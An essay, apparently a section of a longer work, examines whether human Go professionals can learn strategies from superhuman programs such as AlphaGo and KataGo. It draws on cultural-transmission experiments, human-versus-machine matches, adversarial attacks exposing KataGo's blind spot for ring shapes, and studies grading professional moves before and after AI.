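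Professionals publish their games, so they can pool their results. But the records that Beheim and colleagues analysed contain 31,137 games from 1956 to 2009, or about 577 a year. At that rate, it would take 34 years to collect enough games to compare two first moves, even if half the games opened with each. Opponents would change their replies during that time, so the earlier results would not show how well each move does against the later replies. In less than ten years, White's most common reply to an opening on the 4-4 point fell from nearly 80% of games to about 30%, as players found replies that did better.

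Later moves are even harder to compare, because the same position rarely comes up again. Kierulf (2017), in *Moves to Unique Game*, searched almost 90,000 professional games and found that by about move 12, half had reached a position with no precedent in the collection. Players can group games that share a corner sequence, but the value of that sequence depends on the rest of the board.

Collecting more games doesn't help if nobody plays the right continuation. Suppose an invasion wins 47% of games with the textbook continuation and 52% with a shorter one. If everyone plays the textbook version, the invasion will still look bad after a million games. Even if one player in ten tries the shorter version, the invasion will win only 47.5% overall. People who choose first moves by their overall record will stop playing it, so they won't discover that the problem was the textbook continuation.

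These figures limit what people can learn from results alone, but professionals also analyse positions and discuss games afterwards. Someone could have noticed through analysis that the last exchange strengthened the wall. But to judge whether the trade was worthwhile, they had to weigh a corner against a wall, which they had learned to do from the same teachers and games. In any case, a shortage of games isn't a structural barrier, because more time would remove it. Players could have represented both continuations without knowing which was better.

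### What professionals copy

Beheim and colleagues tested whether professionals follow one another. They studied Black's first move, which was nearly always on the 4-4 point or the neighbouring 3-4 point, in games by 207 players who each had at least 50 games as Black. For each game, they estimated the probability of a 4-4 opening mainly from how often the player and other professionals had used it in the previous two years, and how well it had worked for the player and for the others.

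An average player had an estimated 53.2% chance of opening on the 4-4 point. For someone who had used it in 60% of their own recent games, the estimate rose to 58.7%. When 60% of all recent professional games had opened on the 4-4 point, the estimate rose to 59.0%, even after the researchers allowed for the player's own habits. If the 4-4 opening was also winning ten percentage points more often than its rival, the estimate reached 61.4%. The move's popularity among other players therefore predicted choices about as well as personal habit did.

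Players varied greatly in how closely they followed general trends. Lee Sedol was among those who followed them most closely, while Takemiya almost ignored them. Professionals followed trends most between the ages of 14 and 18, then relied more on their own experience in their twenties. That is a sensible way to learn, but it means that players adopt the profession's habits before they have many results of their own to compare them with.

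Takemiya's career also shows how little evidence can start a trend. He began using the 4-4 opening in a new way in 1968, and by 1977 professionals were playing the 4-4 opening in 78% of games. In his first five years of using it this way, he won 64% of his games, compared with an average of 61.5% for Black. Even if he had played all 520 of his recorded games as Black in those years, luck would typically have moved his win rate by about two points. He may also have been stronger than his opponents.

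Beheim and colleagues could not tell whether players were copying successful moves or successful people. They point out that copying success can spread useless or even harmful habits that did not cause it. Good habits can also be lost. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) describes a reply for White that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, singled it out as poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. He may have been right, but once players stopped using the move, there were no new games to test his judgment.

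Still, Go players have changed their standard practice without help from machines. For the later study, Beheim examined 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. In the early 1930s, young professionals including Go Seigen abandoned openings that had been standard for generations and tried radically different ones. Most of these experiments disappeared after the war, although a few survived. Another opening vanished in Japan before 1868 and returned in the late twentieth century with new continuations. Since players had made such changes before, they might eventually have reconsidered the 3-3 invasion as well, which counts against the claim that humans could not even have discovered such strategies.

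Beheim also found conditions that make such changes less likely. Openings were most varied after the war, when players formed many small communities, and became less varied as those communities merged into a few large ones. The variety of first moves reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. When everyone studies the same games, good ideas spread quickly, but fewer groups keep playing an unfashionable move long enough to develop it.

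### Whether people keep what machines find

In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) use the title term for culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that intelligent machines change all three processes by which culture evolves: *variation*, the production of new ideas; *transmission*, the passing of ideas from one person to another; and *selection*, which determines the ideas people keep. AlphaGo supplied variation with the 3-3 invasion, which professionals were not playing, and they learned it from published games. Programs also help with selection, because a player can ask one to compare two continuations and get an answer based on far more games than a whole profession could play.

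This account is a framework for research rather than a test of what people can learn. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues had already run such a test in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022). They used *transmission chains*, in which each participant sees the previous participant's solution before attempting the same problem. The problem was a network of six nodes joined by arrows, and following an arrow added or subtracted up to 140 points. Participants watched the previous player's path, then had 15 seconds to enter their own path of eight moves.

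People doing this task tend to stop considering a path once it includes a large loss, even if large gains follow. The researchers built an algorithm with the opposite tendency and adjusted it to score about as well as a person. They then ran 1,600 chains of eight players and put the algorithm second in half of them. The 177 human participants each took part in many chains. In networks where the human tendency was harmful, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected without the algorithm. The next person gained about 13 points, which could have been due to chance, and later players gained nothing.

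People also copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from human players with the same score. They didn't know whether they were watching a human or the algorithm, so prejudice against machines can't explain the difference. In chains without an algorithm, too, people copied less from paths with many large losses.

These results are a serious objection to the exposure explanation, because the participants had seen better solutions and those solutions still disappeared. If Go players also pass on only what suits their way of thinking, then a tradition's blind spots may come from the human mind, with culture only spreading them.

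The bias in this experiment, an aversion to early losses, only partly fits the 3-3 invasion. People with that bias should have liked the move, because it takes territory at once and its costs come later. Teachers warned about those later costs. The bias fits the final exchange better, because players secured the corner immediately when they could have left it slightly unsafe and kept the wall weak.

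The experiment also gave people little chance to learn. They saw one solution to each network, had seconds to respond, and never saw the same network again. Professional Go players can return to a program every day and use it to explore a single position. In a comment on an essay by Karlsson, an amateur player describes how this works. When the program recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, the player plays that reply and lets the program continue. Eventually the player sees which stone makes the refutation fail, and knows what to look for next time.

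*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that gave people more opportunity. It divided 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. Players made ten moves through a larger network, and the best plan was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach a region where each move earned 400. This plan could score up to 2,650 points, while always taking the largest immediate gain could score no more than 2,000.

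From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched this person or machine solve four networks, copied each solution, and tried each network themselves. Then they solved four new networks without help, so they had to learn the general plan rather than just repeat a path.

In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the plan, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. Nine of the 15 populations kept using the plan in every later generation, and the other six lost it at some point. In each generation that could learn from others, 30% to 50% of players described the plan in writing, although the next generation would not see what they wrote.

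So people can overcome this kind of bias after four demonstrations. At most, it stops them from discovering the plan themselves, and even that is doubtful, because the first generation had only five minutes to practise and one person in a later generation did find it. At one discovery for every 600 people, a community of several thousand would probably produce a few, but it is harder for everyone else to notice that the discoverer is right.

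The experiment displayed scores, which made it easy to choose successful teachers. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated populations whose members picked teachers at random, adding machines no longer helped the population keep the best plan. Go is closer to the random case when an advantage is small, because a player who finds a move that adds two percentage points to the chance of winning doesn't visibly win more often. AlphaGo's victories gave professionals another reason to pay attention, much as Go Seigen's reputation had in 1996. Their trust in the program, as well as the quality of the idea, therefore helps explain why they took up the 3-3 invasion so quickly.

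The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly why one strategy lasted longer than the other. In pilot versions of the second task, people found simple strategies without help from machines but could not learn and pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves, so the researchers chose a task between these extremes. It shows that a machine can find something people overlook yet can easily learn, but not how many of a Go program's ideas are like that. People may fail to pass on a complex strategy because they had only a few minutes to learn it, or because they face a structural limit and could not keep it in mind however long they practised.

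## Match results from 2016 to 2026

Professional Go players have had years to learn from the programs and strong reasons to try. Their matches against the programs show how much stronger one side is than the other, but it is harder to tell from them why the stronger side won, or whether it used ideas the loser could not have had.

### Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

Before AlphaGo, programs beat top professionals only with a large head start. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* mentions wins by Zen and Crazy Stone, two leading programs of the time, with handicaps of four or five stones. Lee had seen AlphaGo's five games against Fan Hui, who was not among the world's top 300 players. According to Scientific American, he predicted that he would win 5–0 or, on a bad day, 4–1. In *8 years later*, he admits that he had expected an easy victory. But the program had improved greatly since it played Fan.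 Lee resigned the first three games, won the fourth and resigned the fifth.

Lee Sedol won the fourth game with move 78, a wedge in the centre of the board. AlphaGo replied badly and, according to Wikipedia, resigned at move 180. DeepMind saw the loss as a sign of a "knowledge gap", a phrase that TechYes quotes, and worked on making the program handle such positions better. So even in 2016, a weaker human player could judge a position better than AlphaGo.

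In May 2017 Ke Jie played a later version, AlphaGo Master, which had already won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Ke lost all three games, the first by only half a point. Okun, reporting from the event in China, thought AlphaGo had let Ke come that close, and professionals there remarked that it tended to play slowly when ahead. AlphaGo did not take the margin of victory into account, so the score of a game it won is a poor measure of how much stronger it was.

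### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, South Korea's Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He received two handicap stones, and KataGo got only half a point of compensation for playing White, which together gave him a lead of about 18.5 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose this handicap because he thought humans could not win an even game and three stones would make him the favourite. Before the match, according to Chosun Online, he put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%.

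Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, in which it could evaluate 26,000 variations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. Early in the first game, KataGo approached one of his corners from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point, but it took him out of the positions he had spent a month preparing. In the middle of the game he tried to split KataGo's stones, and the estimated winning chances favored KataGo for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in a corner. He resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind.

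In the second game KataGo invaded a corner at the 3-3 point. Shin could have answered simply but chose a long variation that professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, this 53-move sequence took about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board. That left KataGo less room to catch up. Later Shin abandoned his plan to avoid fighting and cut a large white group in two. His estimated winning chance dipped to 89% at one point, but he won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

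Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in *Go Lives* that Shin had memorised KataGo's answers to the complications of this joseki, in which other strong players still make errors. Remembering 53 moves does not require a new strategic concept, but choosing to use them to leave less of the board open is closer to one, since a player could apply the same idea with other sequences to protect a lead.

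Shin won the third game by 11.5 points after 221 moves, which gave him the series. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. He told The Korea Times that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and that his victory did not compare with Lee's single win in 2016. Before the match, some analysts thought a human might need six stones. The commentator Park Jung-sang, who holds the top professional rank, said that even three stones would have been difficult if players had not spent the past ten years learning from AI.

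Morse was cautious for a different reason. He believes that the organisers left off KataGo's mode for handicap games, and that the program could not search during Shin's turns. Its developer, David Wu, trained this mode by playing a version that searches more against one that searches less, so that it learns to play moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer wrongly. When Wu introduced the mode, he noticed that KataGo no longer began handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 point. Posting as lightvector, he suggested that the invasion might settle things too quickly and make the game too easy for the weaker side. His suggestion fits the second game, in which KataGo's 3-3 invasion gave Shin the chance to settle a quarter of the board.

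The margin of the third game is weak evidence of how Shin would do in an even game. He began 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he lost only seven points, about what White receives as compensation in an even game. Morse pointed out that this might suggest Shin could have kept an even game close, but did not believe it. According to Shin, KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, so it may never have pressed him as hard as a stronger player could have.

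### Search, errors and concepts

A program may beat a professional because it examines more continuations or follows them further, because it applies the same concepts with fewer errors, or because it has better concepts. Only better concepts would bear directly on whether a machine has ideas that people cannot grasp, and the result of a match doesn't show which advantage produced it.

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero with and without search to show how much looking ahead helps it. They used the *Elo* scale, on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning 75% of games. Without search, the program played the move to which its network gave the highest probability.

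| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search therefore adds 2,130 points. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, or odds of 3 to 1, and every further 200 points multiplies the odds by about three. With search, AlphaGo Zero would be favoured over its own network by more than 100,000 to 1. The network alone would win about 2% of its games against the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee.

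KataGo is also much stronger with search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated its strength on a scale where the best human was rated 3,845. Without search, the strongest KataGo network available to them rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With eight simulated continuations per move it reached 3,063, which would place it in the world's top 500, and with 512 it reached 4,500. These estimates assume that rating differences between programs also hold against people, which nobody has checked at such high levels.

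A professional who loses to one of these programs may therefore know everything its network has learned, but lose because the program checks more continuations. No one can work through thousands of them in 20 seconds, but this inherent limit on calculation doesn't restrict the concepts that people can form.

Humans may still have something to learn from the network, even though it plays only at professional level without search. Professionals reach that level partly by reading ahead, and they would presumably be much weaker if they had to play the first move that looked right. The network may therefore judge positions better than any human does.

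A program's strength also cannot be divided neatly into search and judgement, because the search relies on the network. When Silver and colleagues kept AlphaGo Zero's search method and training games but varied the design of the network, the best design gained about 1,200 Elo points over the old one. Some of this gain came from faster computation, but much came from more accurate evaluation. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from its own searches, so some of its ability to evaluate positions without searching comes from earlier searches.

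Morse thinks that judgement was the main difference in Shin's match. He also thinks Shin read ahead better than KataGo in all three games. But after reading out two continuations, Shin might be eight points ahead in one and about as far ahead in the other, in completely different positions. To choose between them he would have to weigh every detail correctly, which Morse says is "not humanly possible". That would come close to ruling out unaided use, because the player knows all the details but cannot combine them accurately enough during a game. However, this is one teacher's impression, and better judgement need not involve any new concept, since one player can count the same territory and influence more accurately than another.

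Small inaccuracies are enough to lose a game. Black makes about 110 moves in a game as long as Shin's third. If those moves lose a sixth of a point each on average, Black gives up the whole 18.5-point advantage without making a move that a commentator would call a mistake. Morse says that most human losses to AI happen this way. A player might make five errors of a fifth of a point each, none large enough to notice.

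### Has a human caught up with the AlphaGo of 2016?

Chosun Online also reports an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones for an even game against today's KataGo. Shin won with only two. If the two handicaps are comparable, he is at least as strong as the program that beat Lee, and humans have caught up with it in ten years. They would have either learned any concepts it used or found another way to play equally well.

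Three games are very little evidence. If Shin's chance of winning each game was 10%, as he thought beforehand, he had less than a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three, so he had probably been too pessimistic. But a player with a 30% chance in each game would win at least two about one time in five, and would still need more than two stones for an even contest.

Chosun Online does not say who made the estimate or how. The estimate may be too low. In 2017 David Silver said that Master could give a three-stone handicap to the version that played Lee. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, and Wang and colleagues think that recent versions of KataGo are probably even stronger. A wider gap between the programs would make Shin's result more impressive.

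Silver also warned that handicaps between programs do not convert directly into handicaps for humans. AlphaGo tended to play slowly when ahead, so with three free stones it might give a stronger opponent many chances to catch up. A human might need fewer stones than AlphaGo because humans are better at protecting a lead, even if they don't play better Go. Shin spent months studying KataGo and won his second game by closing off a large part of the board. That strategy suits a player who starts 18.5 points ahead, but it would not have won an even game against the AlphaGo that Lee faced.

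The estimate may refer to KataGo at full strength, whereas Shin faced a program that had 20 seconds a move, did no calculation during his turns and apparently used no handicap mode. His opponent was not necessarily weak, since Wang and colleagues judged an earlier KataGo network to be superhuman when it simulated more than 128 continuations a move, and the program in the match reportedly simulated 26,000. Still, a stronger setting might have turned Shin's 4.5-point win into a loss.

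Professionals usually do worse at this handicap. Many of them take two stones in casual online games against FineArt, another leading program, and Morse estimates that FineArt wins around 90% of the time. Players in those games have only a minute a move and no prize money at stake, so they probably play below their best. Shin's result shows that the best human can beat a superhuman program with two stones under favourable conditions. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that he has reached the level of the 2016 machine.

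### The pattern that KataGo misjudged

A stronger player can lack concepts that a weaker one has. Wang and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. The resulting *adversary* lost to amateurs but won 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

The adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. A human looking at the board would see the danger and could easily avoid it. But KataGo usually put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the whole ring. Extra search did not solve the problem. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

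By 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, had learned the method from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

In December 2022, Wu began to fix the weakness by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo, using a slightly different form of the same trap.

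Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. The first was a set of KataGo networks that had trained on such positions for much longer, but a newly trained adversary still won 56% of its games against the strongest of them. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the final version of KataGo, then won 81% of its games against that version. The third was a Go program built around a *transformer*, a type of network with a different internal layout, and it had the same weakness.

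Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". That may be slightly overstated. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, one with a closed ring and one without, and found that a few of the values inside KataGo's network differed sharply. The network's values therefore reflected some difference, but it lacked a concept that carried over to new positions. After training on some rings, it still misjudged others with a different size or interior, although humans find them all equally easy to handle.

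This reverses the usual picture, in which the machine uses ideas that people cannot follow. It also shows how hard it is to explain why a player lacks a concept. Since a transformer has the same blind spot, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that learns only by playing itself rarely faces an opponent that plays differently, so it may never have to correct a bad way of judging groups. This resembles the exposure explanation for human players, but many examples of the missing pattern did not fully fix the problem, so exposure alone may not be enough for a machine either.

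Morse said that by August 2026 the obvious versions of the trap no longer worked against KataGo, and Shin had not used them. Morse expects the program to have other weaknesses that are harder for people to understand. The ring became famous partly because it is easy to explain, so it isn't good evidence of how often a human concept would correct a machine.

### Could anyone see AlphaGo's strength?

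Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argued during the 2016 match that people could not see how strong AlphaGo was. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, noted that professionals had thought Lee was doing well in the first two games until play shifted in AlphaGo's favour. He suspected that there had been no such shift, and that Lee might have been losing ground steadily through subtle errors while the board looked balanced to every human watching.

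Yudkowsky distinguished two ways a program's play might be beyond us. In the first, which he called *cognitive uncontainability*, the program chooses a move that people had not considered, because it searches more possibilities. In the strong form, people lack the knowledge to foresee the move's consequences, so they cannot see that it is good even after the program has played it. He concluded that anyone who thinks they have spotted a mistake by AlphaGo should assume the mistake is their own, like someone who thinks they see a profitable pattern in share prices.

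Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note he added to the essay that Lee's win in the fourth game was a problem for this argument. AlphaGo now looked to him "superhuman with bugs", making some moves too clever for humans to understand and a few that were simply bad. The ring attack later confirmed that a person can recognise a serious error by a superhuman program. According to Morse, Shin also sometimes says that a move KataGo recommends is an error and explains which move he thinks is better.

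Yudkowsky's advice is still sound for most positions. While studying a game that KataGo played against itself, Morse thought the program had missed a clever tactic 50 moves ahead. Its data showed that it had found the tactic but allowed it because the alternatives gave the program less chance of avoiding a narrow loss. Morse had not seen this from the moves alone, but understood it easily with the data.

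The tools for judging a game have also changed. In 2016, spectators had to estimate the score themselves, and they could not see the win probability that AlphaGo was trying to maximize. KataGo estimates the lead in points, which broadcasters can show on screen. Viewers of Shin's first game could watch his lead shrink, even if they could not have detected the change unaided.

To explain strong uncontainability, Yudkowsky imagined people in the eleventh century looking at the plans for an air conditioner. They would not see why it should cool a house, because they did not know how pressure relates to heat. But they had the same kind of brain as people today and could have understood it with enough teaching. His example describes a lack of knowledge, and under the exposure explanation, the professionals were bewildered in 2016 for the same reason.

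## Professional games before and after AI

Shin Jin-seo's match shows what one exceptional player could do after ten years of study with programs. To see how other professionals have changed, researchers can use a program to grade each move in their recorded games, including games played decades before the program existed. If professionals had lacked only exposure to better play, their grades should have risen once strong programs became available. Researchers found that the grades did rise, but mostly in the opening, which players can prepare at home.

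### How a program grades a move

The usual method compares the player's move with the move the program would choose in the same position. The program estimates the player's chance of winning after each move, and the difference measures how much worse the player's move is.

Suppose the program gives the player a 52% chance of winning after the move it would choose and 49% after the move the player made. The player's move was three percentage points worse. If the player's next two moves are 0 and 1.5 points worse than the program's choices, the average loss over the three moves is 1.5 points. Papers report this loss differently. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) would record the first move as a gap of 3. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the loss from 100,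 which gives 97. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) would record the move as −3.

How much a mistake lowers a player's chance of winning depends on more than the territory it loses. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by the competitive player tuesdaybornwhale, gives an example from a program run on a home computer. On an empty board, the program gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation and 44% with 6.5, so a single point changes White's chance by 16 percentage points. A player whose chance has already fallen to 10% can lose at most another 10 percentage points, however bad the blunder. The measure therefore exaggerates early mistakes compared with late ones. It is safer for comparing the same stage of the game in different years.

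The measure also rewards agreement with the program, because any move that matches the program's choice gets a perfect grade, even if that choice is wrong. For example, players might choose between two equally good moves, one of which the program mistakenly rates 0.8 points lower. If 20% of players chose the higher-rated move before they could study with the program and 70% do so afterwards, the average grade rises by 0.4 points even though their moves are no better.

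This is most worrying when players have trained with the same program that grades their moves. Both Shin and colleagues (2021) and Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaGo Zero that many professionals studied with. Shin and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, which is also popular for training. Grades from a different program would provide a partial check, and Facebook AI (2019) published its own program's analysis of 87,000 professional games. But programs that learn by playing themselves can make the same mistake, as the ring attack showed. Still, the grading programs are so much stronger than the players that most of their grades are probably right.

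### When professional play improved

Shin and colleagues (2023) graded more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each move, or 58 billion in all. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. One possible exception came in the 1980s, when the first ten moves seemed to improve a little and then get worse. The researchers suggest that players may have found better openings but dropped them because they did not see how good the openings were.

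Human brains did not change in 2016, so players must have improved because they had new material to learn from. This favours the exposure explanation over the idea that professionals had already reached the limit of what people can play. It is also consistent with the idea that humans can't discover some strategies themselves, which predicts a long plateau until a machine supplies new ideas. But inherited practice could have produced the same plateau even if humans were able to discover those strategies.

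Choi and colleagues measured the rise more closely, using the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. In February 2017 an update to Leela made it the first publicly available Go program stronger than any human. Before the update, the average move lowered the player's winning chance by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the average drop was about 0.76 points smaller. The improvement grew from about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the release to 1.3 points by the end of 2019. Moves that lowered the player's winning chance by ten points or more became a third less common.

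Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so an average gain of 0.76 percentage points per move adds up to about 11 percentage points. That is worth about 0.7 points on the board at tuesdaybornwhale's rate of 16 percentage points to one point of score. The conversion is rough because it uses a different program and an empty board, but it suggests that the improvement in the opening was small compared with the 18.5-point lead that Shin Jin-seo needed against KataGo.

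Strong opponents seem to have mattered more than extra practice. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than professionals.

### Seeing moves and seeing evaluations

AlphaGo's games showed professionals how a superhuman program plays. Leela Zero, released in October 2017, let them use such a program to analyze any position. Shin and colleagues (2021) used this difference to study what players need in order to learn. They graded 1.3 million moves from games between Korean professionals, played from January 2014 to March 2020. Average move quality barely improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It improved much more after Leela Zero came out.

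The researchers conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning and not from its moves alone. "Reasoning" here means Leela Zero's display of several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation, without an explanation of why one move is better. Players can use this display to test ideas, but it is also excellent for memorising sequences, because it gives the recommended answer to every reply an opponent might choose. AlphaGo's published games offered far fewer sequences to copy.

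The delay may have other causes. Professionals may have needed more than a year to absorb AlphaGo's games, in which case some of the later improvement came from those games. The grades also came from Leela Zero, so they would have risen after its release if players had only picked up its preferences without playing better.

South Korea's military service provides a comparison group. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and professionals in the army had little access to powerful computers. Those outside the army improved after Leela Zero's release, while those inside showed no clear improvement. This makes it unlikely that a change in the judge or in the style of play raised everyone's grades. But soldiers could also play in at most one tournament a month and saw less of their colleagues, so the comparison cannot show whether access to programs, practice or discussions mattered most.

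Choi and colleagues did not know who used a program either, so they compared groups likely to differ in how much they used one. Before February 2017, players under 27 and older players made moves of similar quality. Afterward, the younger group improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more and became more likely than the older group to choose Leela Zero's top-ranked move. Professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower and no AlphaGo match had taken place.

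The age comparison also provides evidence that doesn't depend on a program's evaluation of moves. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Some of that change would have happened anyway, as young players matured and older ones declined. After allowing for ranking and for differences between individual players, Choi and colleagues estimated that the younger group gained 2.4 percentage points. Opening moves that the program rated more highly accounted for only about a fifth of that gain.

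### Fewer ways to play a corner

Choi, Kang and colleagues, who compared younger and older players, also looked at what players had changed. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), they used about 15 million moves by more than 1,700 professionals from 2003 to 2021. They studied *standard patterns*, defined as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play first develops. These are close to what players call joseki.

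The patterns that professionals had used most often quickly went out of fashion after 2017. Four of the five that replaced them had been rare before. The most popular new pattern had almost never been played, but soon accounted for 18.7% of all the patterns played. By the program's estimate, the new favourites also left the two sides with more equal chances, as a joseki is supposed to.

Professionals also settled on far fewer patterns. The four most common together made up 8% to 13% of the total for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37%. The sum of the squares of each pattern's share, which measures concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is equivalent to going from about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

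The change affected some parts of the opening more than others. Beheim looked only at the first two moves and found that the programs' influence on them was small and brief. Players had apparently been starting in good places, but the programs chose different follow-up moves.

A smaller repertoire could mean that everyone has understood why a few sequences are best, or that everyone is copying the same source. Choi and colleagues also found that players now spend less time on these patterns during games and more on the later stages, which suggests that they arrive knowing the patterns by heart. A player who has memorized a sequence may also understand it, but when two professionals play out eight prepared moves, the game record doesn't show whether either could have worked them out.

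### How much players could have memorised

Shin and colleagues (2023) tested whether memory could explain the improvement. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of professional moves, and found that the rest had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent in the records by move 21, so nobody could have memorised the best move for the whole board. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorised line should have run out.

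According to tuesdaybornwhale, these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how Go players use memory. Players memorise sequences for one corner or side, and these sequences hardly affect one another early in the game. tuesdaybornwhale describes a practice game that, at move 7, no longer matched any game in a database of 80,000. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

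Simple arithmetic supports this objection. A player who knows just 20 sequences for each corner can combine them in 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 ways, even before varying the order. Players who used only memorised sequences would therefore keep producing board positions that no one had seen.

The other tests have similar problems. In the opening, several moves are often nearly as good as the program's first choice, and professionals know many of them. A player who has memorised the second choice will still improve the average after the researchers exclude every move that matches the first. An opponent who departs from the first choice may also be following a line both players know.

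The same difficulty affects the study's main result about *novel moves*. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that created a sequence absent from all earlier games in the collection. This move tended to come earlier in the game after superhuman programs arrived. The change remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the older records, so that copying one of those games would no longer count as new. But a familiar corner sequence can still be part of an unfamiliar board, so professionals could depart from earlier games sooner while using fewer corner patterns.

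The novel moves also improved more than other moves did. Before the programs arrived, they graded about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after the researchers allowed for the player and the move number. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.52 points, to about 0.09. Novel moves were therefore still slightly worse, although Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that they had overtaken moves that players already knew. The comparison isn't really with known moves either. Each game has only one novel move in this sense, usually an early one, so most of the "other" moves were played when the game no longer matched any recorded game.

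These results show that professionals don't merely recite whole games by a program. They don't show how much of the improvement came from corner sequences, which players can learn without understanding them. Players still need some judgement to choose a sequence that suits the rest of the board, but tuesdaybornwhale estimates that a tournament game contains no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60.

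### The middle game

A player who understands a program's ideas should be able to use them after the prepared sequences end. Shin and colleagues (2021) found improvement in each player's first 50 moves, which takes the game to about move 100. In *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, tuesdaybornwhale puts the limit too low, arguing that there is no evidence players can use the ideas this way because all the improvement comes before move 60. Gains between moves 60 and 100 are harder to explain by memorised corners, since tuesdaybornwhale says local positions have become complicated and connected by then.

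The improvement did not extend to later moves. From each player's 51st move to the 140th, the average loss per move was about the same after Leela Zero as before AlphaGo. Players still had much room to improve early in this range, since the average loss was largest between each player's 31st and 60th moves.

Choi and colleagues found a similar decline when they added later moves to their comparison of younger and older players. Over the first 30 moves of the game, the younger group's extra gain averaged 0.203 points a move. Over the first 180 it averaged 0.050. If all the games had lasted that long, the average for moves 31 to 180 would be

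(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) ÷ 150 ≈ 0.019 points a move,

or about a tenth of the early figure. Younger players presumably used the programs more, but this gave them hardly any extra advantage once the opening was over.

Memorisation easily explains this, since middle-game positions are too varied to prepare. Exposure could explain it too. A student may see the same corner sequence hundreds of times but a particular middle-game idea only now and then, each time in different surroundings, and so could need many years to learn it. The same pattern would also appear if good middle-game play required weighing more features than people can keep in mind, so that they couldn't use the programs' ideas unaided. A commenter on tuesdaybornwhale's essay proposes an explanation in between, that most of the programs' ideas that people can grasp may be in the opening.

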